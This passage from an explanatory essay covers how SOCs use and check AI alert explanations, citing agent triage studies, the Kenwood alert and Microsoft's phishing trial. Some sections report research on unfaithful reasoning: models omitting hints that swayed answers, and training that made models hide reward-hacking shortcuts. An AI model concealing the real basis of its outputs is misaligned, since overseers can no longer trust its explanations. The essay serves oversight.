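Phan and colleagues built several of these steps into a system that writes reports about long-running intrusions. It extracts the claims from a draft, calculates the share that match the evidence, and generates the report again if that share is too low. It also uses more cautious language when the detector is less confident. In tests with staged attacks, the share of unsupported claims fell from 32% to 8%. At that rate, a report with 12 claims would still contain about one unsupported claim on average.

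The 8% also depends on what counts as evidence. Phan and colleagues include the detector's estimate of how far an attack has progressed and the explanation software's choice of important events. A claim that the intruder had started moving between computers could therefore count as supported because a model estimated that stage, even if no log entry showed it. The measure also ignores omissions, so a report that made only one claim would get a perfect score if that claim were supported. A language model can grade the report as a whole, which *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) examines for SOC reports, but each claim still needs to be looked up even if the overall grade is good.

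Asking for citations doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. Wang and colleagues gave eight language models 216 sets of evidence from simulated attacks, each combining computer, application and network logs. The models had to decide whether the evidence showed an attack's preparation, execution or result, or was too limited to tell, and to cite numbered evidence for every claim. The four answers were equally common, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and the best model was right 44% of the time. Wang and colleagues scored the reasoning separately, and the highest score was about 55 out of 100. Some correct answers came with flawed reasoning, so a company that checks only the verdicts will overestimate how far it can trust the explanations. However, judging an attack's stage is harder than deciding whether to escalate an alert, and the test included no harmless activity.

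A claim that passes all these checks matches an entry in the log, but the entry may still be wrong, and GPT-4's 71-minute connection would pass easily. A match also does not show that the event affected the verdict.

### Language models that investigate and decide

An agent is a language model that can use tools, in this case to search logs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity on a test network, of which 225 came from an attack. Each agent started with one alert, searched the surrounding records, decided whether to dismiss or escalate the alert, and justified its decision. All the agents used GPT-4.1, but they followed five different procedures. The simplest allowed up to three searches and a single decision. The others added step-by-step searching, a majority vote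 among three investigations, a review of the model's own decision, or a set of checking questions.

The simplest agent missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the agent with checking questions missed 70.2%. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Some of those attacks may have been harder to investigate, so the difference doesn't prove that the empty searches caused the dismissals. An empty search may mean only that the agent used the wrong account name or hour, so an explanation that relies on one should include what the agent searched for and the period it covered.

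A company could reject any dismissal that doesn't cite at least one record. Across the five approaches, this would have stopped 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals. It would also have stopped 937 correct ones, and those alerts would then have needed an analyst or further searches.

The model made more errors when it reviewed its own reasons. The agent that reviewed its decisions corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. In 74 of those 95 changes, it had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Using the checking questions corrected 25 errors but made 132 correct decisions wrong. These results are a good reason to check claims against the log with a separate program.

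Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that divides the work among several agents. One proposes a verdict and cites entries in a permanent record of the investigation. Another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or requests more evidence. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or its search was sufficiently complete. It missed 3.1% of the attacks and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

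However, the sample was unusually easy to sort. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts (97.8%) and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have done better than the new system. The results of Tsegai and colleagues are therefore more useful for showing how agents misuse evidence than for predicting how many attacks an agent would catch in a company.

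In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent finds anything beyond what the alert already contains. They replayed incidents in test cloud accounts to produce 794 cases, and used a language model judge that gave credit only for concrete evidence. Their own agent, built at Amazon Web Services, recognised 97.1% of real incidents, rejected 73.4% of false alarms and made an average of 5.67 new findings per case. If the same rates applied to the 509 alerts in the earlier base-rate example, the agent would pass on about 142, including nine real thefts. That would save analysts a lot of work, but about 94% of the alerts they received would still be false.

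Evidence from working SOCs is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only a few tested their systems in real operations, including a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot. For tools that generate text, they recommend measuring the rate of invented content and the change in investigation time.

### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

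To find out whether the cited evidence affected an agent's verdict, a tester can remove it and run the agent again. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so each version needs several runs. In this invented example, the agent's explanations nearly always cite the new address range:

| Evidence given to the agent | Verdict "escalate" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 18 |
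| Familiar addresses instead of new ones | 17 |
| 120 files instead of 480 | 14 |
| Alert label "unusual download volume" instead of "possible data theft" | 6 |

The label affected the agent's verdict most, while the new addresses had little or no effect, although the agent cited them and the log confirms them. An analyst who read only the explanation would mistake the verdict for a second opinion on the alert, when the agent had mostly repeated the suspicion in the alert's name.

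The tester should keep the rest of the evidence fixed and rerun only the final decision, because an agent that can search again may find the same fact elsewhere. As in other removal tests, related facts such as an address and its country have to change together. Substituting an ordinary value is better than leaving a gap, since an agent may treat an empty result as a sign of harmless activity. The same test can expose text that an intruder has planted. If a file is named "approved backup, close this alert", the tester can rename it and see whether the verdict changes.

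When a separate detector raised the alert, the tester has to rerun that detector rather than the language model. Without the failed logins in its input, the language model would probably omit the sentence about them, but the detector would still return 0.91 because it never used them.

Researchers have used similar tests on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

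Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It averaged 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the same happens in security tools, an analyst who sees only the final summary may miss an influence that the reasoning text mentions. These rates are approximate, since Young also found that three ways of judging the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

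Unfaithful reasoning can also show up as contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two logically opposed questions and write a different justification for each. It found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. A SOC could test for this by asking an agent whether the evidence favours theft over a backup and, separately, whether it favours a backup over theft. If the agent answered yes to both, at least one explanation would have been written to fit the question.

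These percentages are not estimates of how often a SOC agent leaves out its real reason, because exam questions differ from log investigations, the researchers planted the hints, and several of the models are old. The basic problem still applies to SOC agents, because alerts contain many things that work like hints, such as a severity rating, a label, or a colleague's note that the case "looks benign". A company can run the same test on its own alerts.

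Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, describes the company's approach to safety for a new model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a related finding from the model's safety card. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, the training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline.

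The run didn't involve security alerts, so the size of the effect may be quite different for them. But a security vendor could create the same incentive by training an agent on ratings of its explanations. Suppose a company doesn't want an employee's nationality to affect verdicts, and reviewers mark down every explanation that mentions it. The agent may learn to leave nationality out of the text while still using it. To check, the company would have to change the nationality in otherwise identical cases and compare the verdicts.

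## Writing records that keep observations and inferences apart

Most of the people who act on an alert after an analyst has checked it will never open the log or watch the video, so they depend on what the analyst writes down. A useful record lists each kind of statement separately and names the person or program that produced each one.

### The download alert as a sentence and as a record

A hurried analyst might pass on the download alert like this:

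> AI has detected with 91% confidence that an employee stole 480 files last night from an unknown location.

This sentence is misleading because it presents a score as a probability, an account as a person, a download as a theft, and a range of new addresses as an unknown location.

Here is the same alert as a separated record, with the missing details invented:

| Field | Entry | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
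| Recorded events | Entries 1 to 480, "file delivered", all for one account, 02:10 to 02:52 local time (UTC+1) | Document store's logging function |
| Derived measures | Total of 480: count of entries 1 to 480. Baseline: mean 120, standard deviation 60, from the account's previous 14 nights. z = (480 − 120) / 60 = 6. Address range: no use by this account in the previous 180 days | Saved queries 1 to 3 |
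| Model inference | Score 0.91, threshold 0.75, alert at 03:00 | Download detector, version 3.2 |
| Explanation | Shapley values, compared with an ordinary night that scores 0.10: volume 0.46, addresses 0.26, hour 0.09. Score when rerun: 0.30 with ordinary volume, 0.50 with familiar addresses, 0.80 at the usual hour | Explanation software, version 1.4 |
| Alert label | "Possible data theft", the name of every alert of this type | Author of the labelling rule, eight months earlier |
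| Analyst's judgement | Remote chance of theft. Find out today who owns the addresses | Analyst on duty, 09:20 |
| Innocent explanations | Night shift: the rota shows none. New company VPN: network team asked at 09:15, no answer yet. Backup: account's owner not reached yet | Analyst on duty, 09:20 |
| Missing data | Nothing shows who was at the keyboard or what happened to the files afterwards. Nobody has collected the laptop's own log | Analyst on duty, 09:20 |
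| Status | Open. Next review at 10:30 | Analyst on duty, 09:20 |

The time zone matters because the hour is one of the indicators. If the log used Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and the employee worked in New York, an entry at 02:10 in January would describe an event at 21:10 the evening before.

The label and the analyst's judgement have separate rows because different people wrote them. If they shared a row, a name someone chose eight months ago could look like a finding about this night. The row for innocent explanations shows how far each check has got, so the next analyst doesn't mistake "no answer yet" for "ruled out". If the network team later confirms that the addresses belong to the new VPN, the analyst changes the judgement and the status. The statement that the account hadn't used the addresses before stays in the record because it is still true.

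The analyst can still write a short handover from this record: "Software flagged an account for downloading 480 files starting at 02:10, four times its usual number, to addresses it hadn't used in 180 days. We don't know who was using the account, and we're checking whether the addresses are our new VPN." This is longer than the original sentence, but it doesn't accuse anyone, and it gives the next person two things to look up.

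### The Kenwood message

The patrol officer at Kenwood High School was responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". A message that kept the inference visible might have read like this at 19:04:

> UNCONFIRMED, 19:04, alert 1904. Camera software flagged an object in a student's hand outside Kenwood High School as a possible gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff have seen the image and passed it on. We have no witness report. School safety staff are reviewing the image. Check the status before acting.

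From 19:06, it would have become:

> CANCELLED, 19:06, alert 1904. School safety staff reviewed the image and found no threat. Please don't send officers in response to this alert. Original message, 19:04: camera software flagged an object in a student's hand as a possible gun, with no report from a witness.

The cancellation comes first so that someone who reads only the first word still sees it. The alert number connects the two messages, and the second message repeats the first for anyone who missed it.

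Better wording alone might not have helped, because the principal had the original alert open when the cancellation arrived as a separate text. The software could have replaced the page behind the link with the cancelled version, sent the cancellation to all 15 people who had received the alert, and asked each of them to acknowledge it. The students' complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot, which would not update, so the software could also print the time, the alert number and "unconfirmed software alert, check status" across the image itself.

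The report was then passed on by phone, where written labels are lost. A dispatcher can recover most of the information in them by asking whether anyone has personally seen a weapon and whether the alert is still active. At 19:17, the honest answers would have been that no one had seen a weapon and that the caller would need to check the alert's status.

A reviewer may also overlook a real gun and wrongly cancel an alert. The record should therefore keep the original image and the reviewer's reason, so that a later viewer can reopen the alert. The word "unconfirmed" might slow the response to a real attack, but the message still gives the location of a possible gun and is sent just as soon. Officers can still drive to the school, knowing that they are going to check an object that software flagged.

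European police have a similar legal duty. Article 7 of the EU's 2016 data protection directive for law enforcement requires member states to have police distinguish, as far as possible, personal data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. If an authority finds it has passed on incorrect data, it must tell the recipient without delay.

### Fields in STIX and OCSF

Two data formats already have places for much of this record. STIX 2.1 is a format for sharing information about cyber threats, and OASIS, a standards body, maintains it. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs and alerts, and its name for an alert is a Detection Finding. The download alert would fit into them roughly as follows:

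| Part of the record | STIX 2.1 | OCSF Detection Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | Observed Data, with first_observed, last_observed, number_observed and object_refs | evidences, raw_data |
| Usual level | No standard field | baselines, inside anomaly_analyses |
| Score | No good match | confidence_score or risk_score |
| Suspicion | Sighting of an Indicator | message, attacks |
| Analyst's conclusion | Note or Opinion | comment, verdict_id |
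| Cancellation | revoked | status_id, and a new event with activity_id 3 ("Close") |

OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines files, accounts, addresses and similar objects as "observed facts about a network or host". An Observed Data object groups such facts and records how many times they were observed and over what period. An Indicator is a pattern to search for, so it can exist before anyone has seen a match. A Sighting links an Indicator to Observed Data.

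In an example from OASIS's *Sighting of Observed Data*, one company, Pym Technologies, describes a piece of malware that another, Oscorp, "believes it has seen". Oscorp's Sighting identifies the malware in the field sighting_of_ref, gives a count and the first and last times it was seen, and lists the Observed Data. A reader who doubts the match can check what Oscorp recorded. A mailing-list message from OASIS (2018) explains that the committee created Observed Data for this purpose.

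STIX's confidence field runs from 0 to 100 and describes how sure the creator is that the information is correct. The detector's 0.91 means something else, so entering it there as 91 repeats the mistake in the misleading sentence.

"Observed" data in STIX can also contain more than observations. A sample in EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Observed Data SDO* lists a single internet address with a number_observed of 50 between 21 December 2017 and 6 January 2018. That number is a derived measure, and the sample doesn't include the time of each sighting. LookingGlass' *scoutTHREAT Observed Data Overview* warns that such totals will probably omit individual timestamps. It also lists analyst reports and detection tools as possible sources, so an "observation" may be another program's conclusion.

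Converting data between products can blur the distinction further. EclecticIQ's software imports Observed Data as its own kind of "Indicator" and tags it to distinguish it from real STIX Indicators. If a later export dropped the tag, an address that somebody had only recorded could be mistaken for one to hunt for or block.

STIX's Location object has a good field for uncertain places. The optional "precision" value is a distance in metres, and the true position may be anywhere within that distance of the given point. For a mobile address, a company shouldn't enter the median lookup error of roughly 200 km, because half of the true positions are further away than that.

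OCSF has more fields for an alert's reasoning. *Detection Finding*, the security company Tenzir's copy of version 1.5.0 of the schema, includes an enrichments field for facts looked up later, such as the location of an address. It is sensible to keep these facts out of the original event. The schema's own example places an address in Socotra, Yemen, but gives coordinates thousands of kilometres away, whichever number comes first. Those coordinates are presumably made up, but a real lookup could be just as wrong. Another field, vendor_attributes, lets a company change an alert's severity without losing the value that the product's maker assigned. The schema can also record the type of detector. Query's documentation of the format for its own software lists types including "Rule", "Behavioral", "Statistical" and "Learning (ML/DL)".

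People can follow the schema without using these fields well. A Detection Finding must have a severity, but the raw data is optional. Tenzir's *Anomaly Analysis* shows that an Anomaly Analysis object must include a list of anomalies, while baselines are only recommended. A valid alert could therefore report a critical anomaly in an account's downloads without giving the usual number.

Some field names are also confusing. According to lmodel's *Class* page for anomalies, which comes from a development version of the schema, observed_pattern can hold values such as "OFF_HOURS", "HIGH_VOLUME" or "UNSEEN", all of which result from comparison with a baseline. The field confidence_id refers to the accuracy of the rule behind the alert, not to the case at hand, while confidence_score is whatever number the source reported. Each piece of evidence can also have its own verdict, which lmodel's *EvidencesVerdictIdEnum*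 describes as typically made by an automated process or an analyst, so readers need to know which of them made it.

OCSF comes closest to repeating what happened at Kenwood when an alert is cancelled. Creating an alert and closing it are separate events. A field called is_alert marks events that deserve attention, and the schema suggests that it would be true for "Create" and false or absent for "Close". If a company forwards only events in which is_alert is true, its recipients will get every alert and no cancellations. Forwarding rules should therefore pass on every later event with the same alert identifier.

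The record of a closed alert can also omit why it was closed. The verdicts include "False Positive" and "Benign", which could separate detection errors from benign triggers. But the status "Suppressed" covers both, so a company that stores only the status loses the distinction.

AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI models and their operations. It also argues that AI "doesn't misinterpret data" in this format because the definitions are consistent. Consistent definitions prevent some errors, but a language model could still easily mistake "observed_pattern: HIGH_VOLUME" for something a sensor recorded. AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, to ratify the format by June 2026. That date had probably slipped, because the title of an August submission, the Russian Federation's *Critical issues in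 the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026), still describes it as a draft.

### Tracing each item to its origin

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a standard for describing where any piece of information came from. It uses three basic types. Entities are the items themselves, activities are the processes that use or produce them, and agents are the people, organisations or software responsible. In the download case:

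| Item | Relation in PROV | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 480 | wasDerivedFrom | Entries 1 to 480 |
| Score of 0.91 | wasGeneratedBy | The detector's run at 03:00 |
| The detector's run | used | The count, the hour and the address search |
| The detector's run | wasAssociatedWith | Download detector, version 3.2 |
| "Possible data theft" | wasAttributedTo | The author of the labelling rule |

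If an analyst later cancels the alert, the relation wasInvalidatedBy can connect it to the review that ended it.

These links are most useful for finding evidence that someone has counted twice. The three indicators in Microsoft's example rule for cloud logins all depend on one address lookup, so in PROV all three chains would lead back to it. Similarly, the chain behind the words "Suspected large transfer" in a log would lead to the tool that added them. PROV doesn't show whether the steps were correct, and the software has to write the links at each step, since adding them afterwards would mean guessing.

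### Source information and judgement in intelligence reports

*Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence reports to make a related distinction between underlying information and the analyst's assumptions and judgements. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the report should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

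The z-score of 6 depends on such an assumption. An analyst could record it as "This assumes that the store logged every download during the baseline period. If it logged only half of them, the z-score is 2."

The Directive also fixes the meaning of words for likelihood:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
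| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Possible" isn't on the list. In the earlier base-rate example, 1.8% of the detector's alerts were thefts, so the correct word for an average alert is "remote", which is why the analyst uses it in the record above. After the account's owner denied having worked that night, the chance of theft rose to about 26%, or "unlikely". Locking the account may still be right, because a one-in-four chance of theft is serious, though many managers would be surprised to see an account locked over something described as unlikely in its own record. The word describes the evidence, but the decision also depends on how much harm would come from wrongly locking the account or wrongly leaving it open.

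In the Directive, likelihood refers to the event, and confidence refers to how good the basis for the judgement is. To prevent confusion, analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. An analyst could write, "Theft is unlikely. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we haven't seen the laptop's log." STIX is less strict, since one of its appendices converts the same likelihood words into values for its confidence field.

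Instead of the four levels used for alerts, the Directive separates what the analyst received from what the analyst concluded. A detector's score counts as received, so an analyst could comply on this point while listing "the system detected data theft" as source information. Another of the Directive's standards helps by requiring a description of the quality of sources and methods. A company applying it to alerts would have to disclose that the source is a model. ExecutiveGov reports that a newer intelligence standard also covers how to cite commercial information, including AI-backed services.

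Analysts who separate observations from inferences should still state a conclusion. The Directive tells them to put the main message first and not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

### What practitioners look for in a report

SOC staff want much the same things. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai at Panasonic collected 35 public guidelines and handbooks and selected 13 to find out what an alert report should contain. They also interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations, most of which had no written criteria for judging reports. The interviews produced 11 criteria.

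Two of the criteria directly concern separating observations from inferences. Criterion 5 is that facts should be accurate, with explicit assumptions and constraints. Criterion 10 is that a third party should be able to follow the links between evidence and conclusions, or, as one analyst said, "reproduce the same reasoning". Practitioners also complained that reports often fail to show how the writer considered other explanations, such as a false alarm.

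Other criteria are meant to prevent the opposite fault, a record that contains only observations. Under criterion 1, a record should state a clear conclusion, and under criterion 7 it should give more than a list of log entries. One data-centre analyst said that SOC reports often just list addresses, so recipients have to investigate again what those systems are for.

Okada and colleagues turned the criteria into a checklist in which preserving evidence is conditional, partly because a separate incident team may handle it. For an alert that could lead to a suspension or a call to the police, the SOC should make sure that someone has kept the evidence before closing the record.

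They then tested whether language models could score reports against the checklist. Their method, MESSALA, gives each item a quick rating, separately breaks the item into specific points to look for in that report, and combines the two results. The test used 40 real reports and ten artificial ones, with 755 ratings. Across six models, the rank correlation with practitioners' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, and the typical error was about one point on a five-point scale. With the best model, the quick rating alone did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.65. Two experienced reviewers who tried out a draft of the checklist also differed, agreeing on whether a report met an item for just over 60% of the items.

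MESSALA was more clearly useful for finding specific faults. The team planted defects in 44 good reports. MESSALA's comments clearly identified 29 and partly identified nine, while the quick method clearly identified 16 and partly identified 15. For 12 of the defects, the team kept the facts and the conclusion but removed the reasoning between them, including words such as "because" and "therefore". MESSALA at least partly identified ten of these.

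These results support using a language model as a first reader, but not the only one. The 44 reports all contained defects, so the test can't show how often the method criticises a sound report. All 40 real reports had also concluded that the alert was harmless. Three practitioners rated the method's comments slightly less accurate than the quick method's, at 3.67 against 4.00, and one said it sometimes overemphasised minor issues.

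Innocent explanations need evidence too. In one report, a building's SOC attributed unusual connections from a newly replaced device to maintenance work that day. This explanation passed the quick method, but MESSALA flagged it because the report didn't link the connections to any specific maintenance task. In the download record, "probably the new VPN" would have the same flaw until the network team confirmed the address range.

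### Keeping enough to reproduce an alert

A record shows what the detector returned. To check that result later, an engineer has to run the detector again, which requires:

- the feature values as the detector received them, including any placeholders for missing data
- the trained detector itself, with its settings and threshold
- the baseline data and the list of peers at that moment
- the versions of outside databases, such as the one that assigns countries to addresses
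- the explanation method's settings, reference case and random seed
- for a language model, the full prompt, the records it retrieved, the model's version and the text it produced

STIX has a similar list for programs that analyse malware. Its Malware Analysis object has separate fields for the versions of the product, the analysis engine, the definitions and the configuration. OASIS explains that a named configuration lets later runs use the same set-up.

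The baseline is the easiest of these to lose. Some detectors leave flagged events out of the baseline until someone resolves them. Suppose an analyst closes the download alert as harmless, which adds that night to the 14 already in the baseline. The mean rises from 120 to 144 and the standard deviation from 60 to about 107. The z-score for the same 480 files is now (480 − 144) / 107, or about 3.1, so a baseline detector with a limit of 4 would no longer raise an alert. An engineer who reran the detector a week later might conclude that the original alert was a mistake, even though the result changed because the alert was closed. The record should therefore contain the baseline's values at the time of the alert, and the company should store a copy of the data behind them.

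The same applies to scores that a product revises later, as Elastic's does. A language model on a vendor's servers is harder to preserve, because the vendor can withdraw the version the company used. The company may then be unable to repeat the run, and the saved prompt and output will be the only evidence of it. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can show whether anyone has altered the saved files, as long as the company stores the hash separately.

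The EU's AI Act sets minimum requirements for some of this record-keeping. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's maker and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties cover the same high-risk systems as the Act's rules on human oversight and follow the same postponed timetable.

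Complying with the Act wouldn't guarantee that anyone could reproduce an alert. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act lists what the logs must include, such as the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, it describes only the purposes of logging, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works. A company could serve those purposes without storing a baseline.

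Six months can also be too short a time to keep login records. The statement that the account hadn't used the address range is based on 180 days of login history. If the company deletes login records after six months, an investigator who reopens the case 60 days later can search only about 120 of those days. To preserve all 180 days, the company would have to copy the relevant history when the alert occurs.

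Data protection law limits how much the company can copy. The EU's rules forbid organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, and of the 509 alerts in the base-rate example, about 500 concern people who did nothing wrong. One solution is to keep the full evidence only for alerts that led to action against someone. For the rest, the company could keep only the score, the outcome and the reason for closing the alert, without names, so that it could still check how its scores relate to outcomes.

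### The objection that no observation is free of interpretation

Philosophers of science have long argued that people can't observe anything without interpreting it. In 1958 Norwood Russell Hanson asked whether two astronomers see the same thing at dawn if one believes the sun is rising and the other believes the earth is turning. On this view, even the observations in the top row of the record include some interpretation.

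Log entries already involve some interpretation. An engineer decided what would count as "file delivered", and the file store may write the same entry when someone opens a preview or a program synchronises a folder. The entry's time depends on how someone set the clock. A video frame has also been altered by the camera's exposure control and compression.

But the record can still be useful if its top row contains some interpretation, as long as it shows each step and who or what took it. The "Produced by" column gives this information, which a single sentence about a thief would leave out. Two people who disagree about whether the night was a theft can still agree that the document store wrote entry 212. If they disagree about what the entry means, they know to ask the store's engineers rather than the maker of the detector.

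Readers may stop questioning anything under a heading such as "Facts", and software makers can put anything they like there. "Recorded by the document store" is a safer heading. For a camera alert, the labels "person" and "raised arms" belong under model inference. A country looked up from an address should have its own line, with the database's name and version.

### The cost in staff time

Analysts don't have time to write the full record by hand for every alert. If each record took ten minutes, 50 alerts a day would take more than eight hours, which is a full shift for one analyst. Software can fill in the first five rows, since it already has the log entries, the queries, the score, the attributions and the label. The analyst then writes the judgement, the innocent explanations, the missing data and the status. If that takes two minutes, 50 alerts take an hour and 40 minutes. These times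 are guesses, but even two extra minutes would be a lot for analysts who spend five minutes on a case, as in the study by Moosmann and colleagues.

The length of the record should therefore depend on the response to the alert. If the analyst dismisses it, the automatic rows and one specific reason are enough, such as "scheduled scan from the address listed in the equipment register". Locking an account, suspending someone or calling the police justifies filling in all nine rows, and these cases are much rarer. Okada and colleagues report that each environment their company monitors produces only one or two reports a day that need review, and that managers spend an average of more than 30 minutes on feedback. Checking a report against ten items with a language model took 196 seconds and cost about four cents.

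An analyst with 40 alerts waiting may also fill in the form carelessly, typing "none" under innocent explanations every time. Readers may then think the analyst checked for them when nobody did. A short list of common causes, each marked "ruled out", "confirmed" or "not checked", would be quicker to fill in and would let a hurried analyst admit to not having checked.

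## How explanations change staff decisions

Staff can like an explanation that makes their decisions worse. To find out whether an explanation helps, a company needs to measure how often staff are right when the system is right, how often they are right when it is wrong, and how long they take. Overall accuracy can hide how often staff catch the system's mistakes. Suppose a detector is right about 90 of 100 alerts. Analysts who always agree with it will also be right about 90, but will catch none of its ten mistakes. Analysts who check for themselves might catch eight of its mistakes but wrongly overrule it eight times, so they would also be right about 90.

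Many published results are averages of this kind. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using an AI investigation platform from Dropzone AI finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy. Those figures don't show what the analysts did when the platform was wrong.

Surveys measure what staff will accept, not how explanations change their decisions. The analysts studied by Rastogi and colleagues were willing to trade some accuracy for relevant explanations. The 720 analysts surveyed for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) wanted either people or software to handle a task completely and had little interest in sharing it. Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive work such as writing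 reports, but rejected them for detection and incident analysis. One of their main concerns was over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

The best evidence on over-reliance among security staff comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the company's AI agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The trial recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each judged 25 emails as malicious or not. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

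- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
- **Blind** (59 analysts) saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but didn't know that software had sorted them.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the same order, along with the agent's verdict and a short justification. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

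The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. To make the agent appear to clear a malicious email, Bono reversed the verdict and attached a justification from a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, came with the justification for a real one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email labelled as harmless and one harmless email labelled as malicious.

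| Email and agent's verdict | Aware analysts who were wrong | Control analysts who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |

Only the second and fourth differences were statistically significant. Each analyst judged one wrongly cleared email, so the last row means about 26 of 56 aware analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. Bono concludes that analysts didn't simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That may be true, but with groups this small, the real difference on wrongly flagged emails could be as large as 25 percentage points.

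At these rates, the aware group would have judged about 83% of the emails in a whole queue correctly, and the control group about 68%. Nearly all of that difference came from harmless emails, on which the aware group raised about three false alarms per analyst and the control group about seven. Both groups caught about four of the five malicious emails, because the aware group did better on the correctly flagged ones but worse on the one that was wrongly cleared.

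The justifications may have made the wrong clearances easier to accept. In Bono's two samples, the agent cites familiar branding as a sign that a newsletter is genuine, but says a malicious email's business context "appears legitimate but is likely abused". These reasons are general enough to fit many emails, so Bono could move them from one to another without an obvious conflict. A justification that included the sender's address and each link's destination would have been much harder to reuse, and would have given analysts something to check.

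The trial can't show how much of the harm came from the justification, because no group saw the verdict alone. The verdict was on the main screen, while the justification was in a separate text file that analysts didn't have to open. The order of the emails may also have mattered, because aware analysts saw the wrongly cleared email among 19 harmless ones, after finishing everything the agent had flagged. The blind group's error rate on that email would show the effect of the order, but Bono's table compares only the other two groups.

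Aware analysts spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group. The whole queue took them about 50 minutes instead of 57, which wasn't a significant difference. (The published table labels its times as seconds per email, but they add up only as minutes per email and per queue.)

The trial's main result is that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent. This figure assumes that analysts review only the emails the agent flags and that software closes the rest. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to that procedure and 17% (13% to 22%, depending on the assumptions) to verdicts and explanations together. Bono also argues that analysts add little by checking cleared emails, because they tend to agree with the agent. But aware analysts still caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails, and nobody would catch any if software closed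 them. A company could instead give analysts a random sample of cleared emails without the verdicts, since the control group caught 83% of the wrongly cleared ones.

Microsoft makes the agent and employs Bono, so an independent replication would be valuable, though Bono published the result least favourable to the product. Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40% and reports that this didn't affect the findings qualitatively. The task was fairly realistic, with real emails, professional analysts, and pay that depended on speed and accuracy.

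### How much to show and in what form

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better with fewer indicators. The assistant, developed at Australia's national science agency, learned from simulated analysts to select the groups of network data, such as packet counts, that seem most relevant to an alert. In the user study, 13 people each classified four alerts with all the data, four with only the selected groups, and four with the option to switch between the two. Twelve of them had never used an intrusion detection system.

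| Result | All features | Selected features | Choice of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
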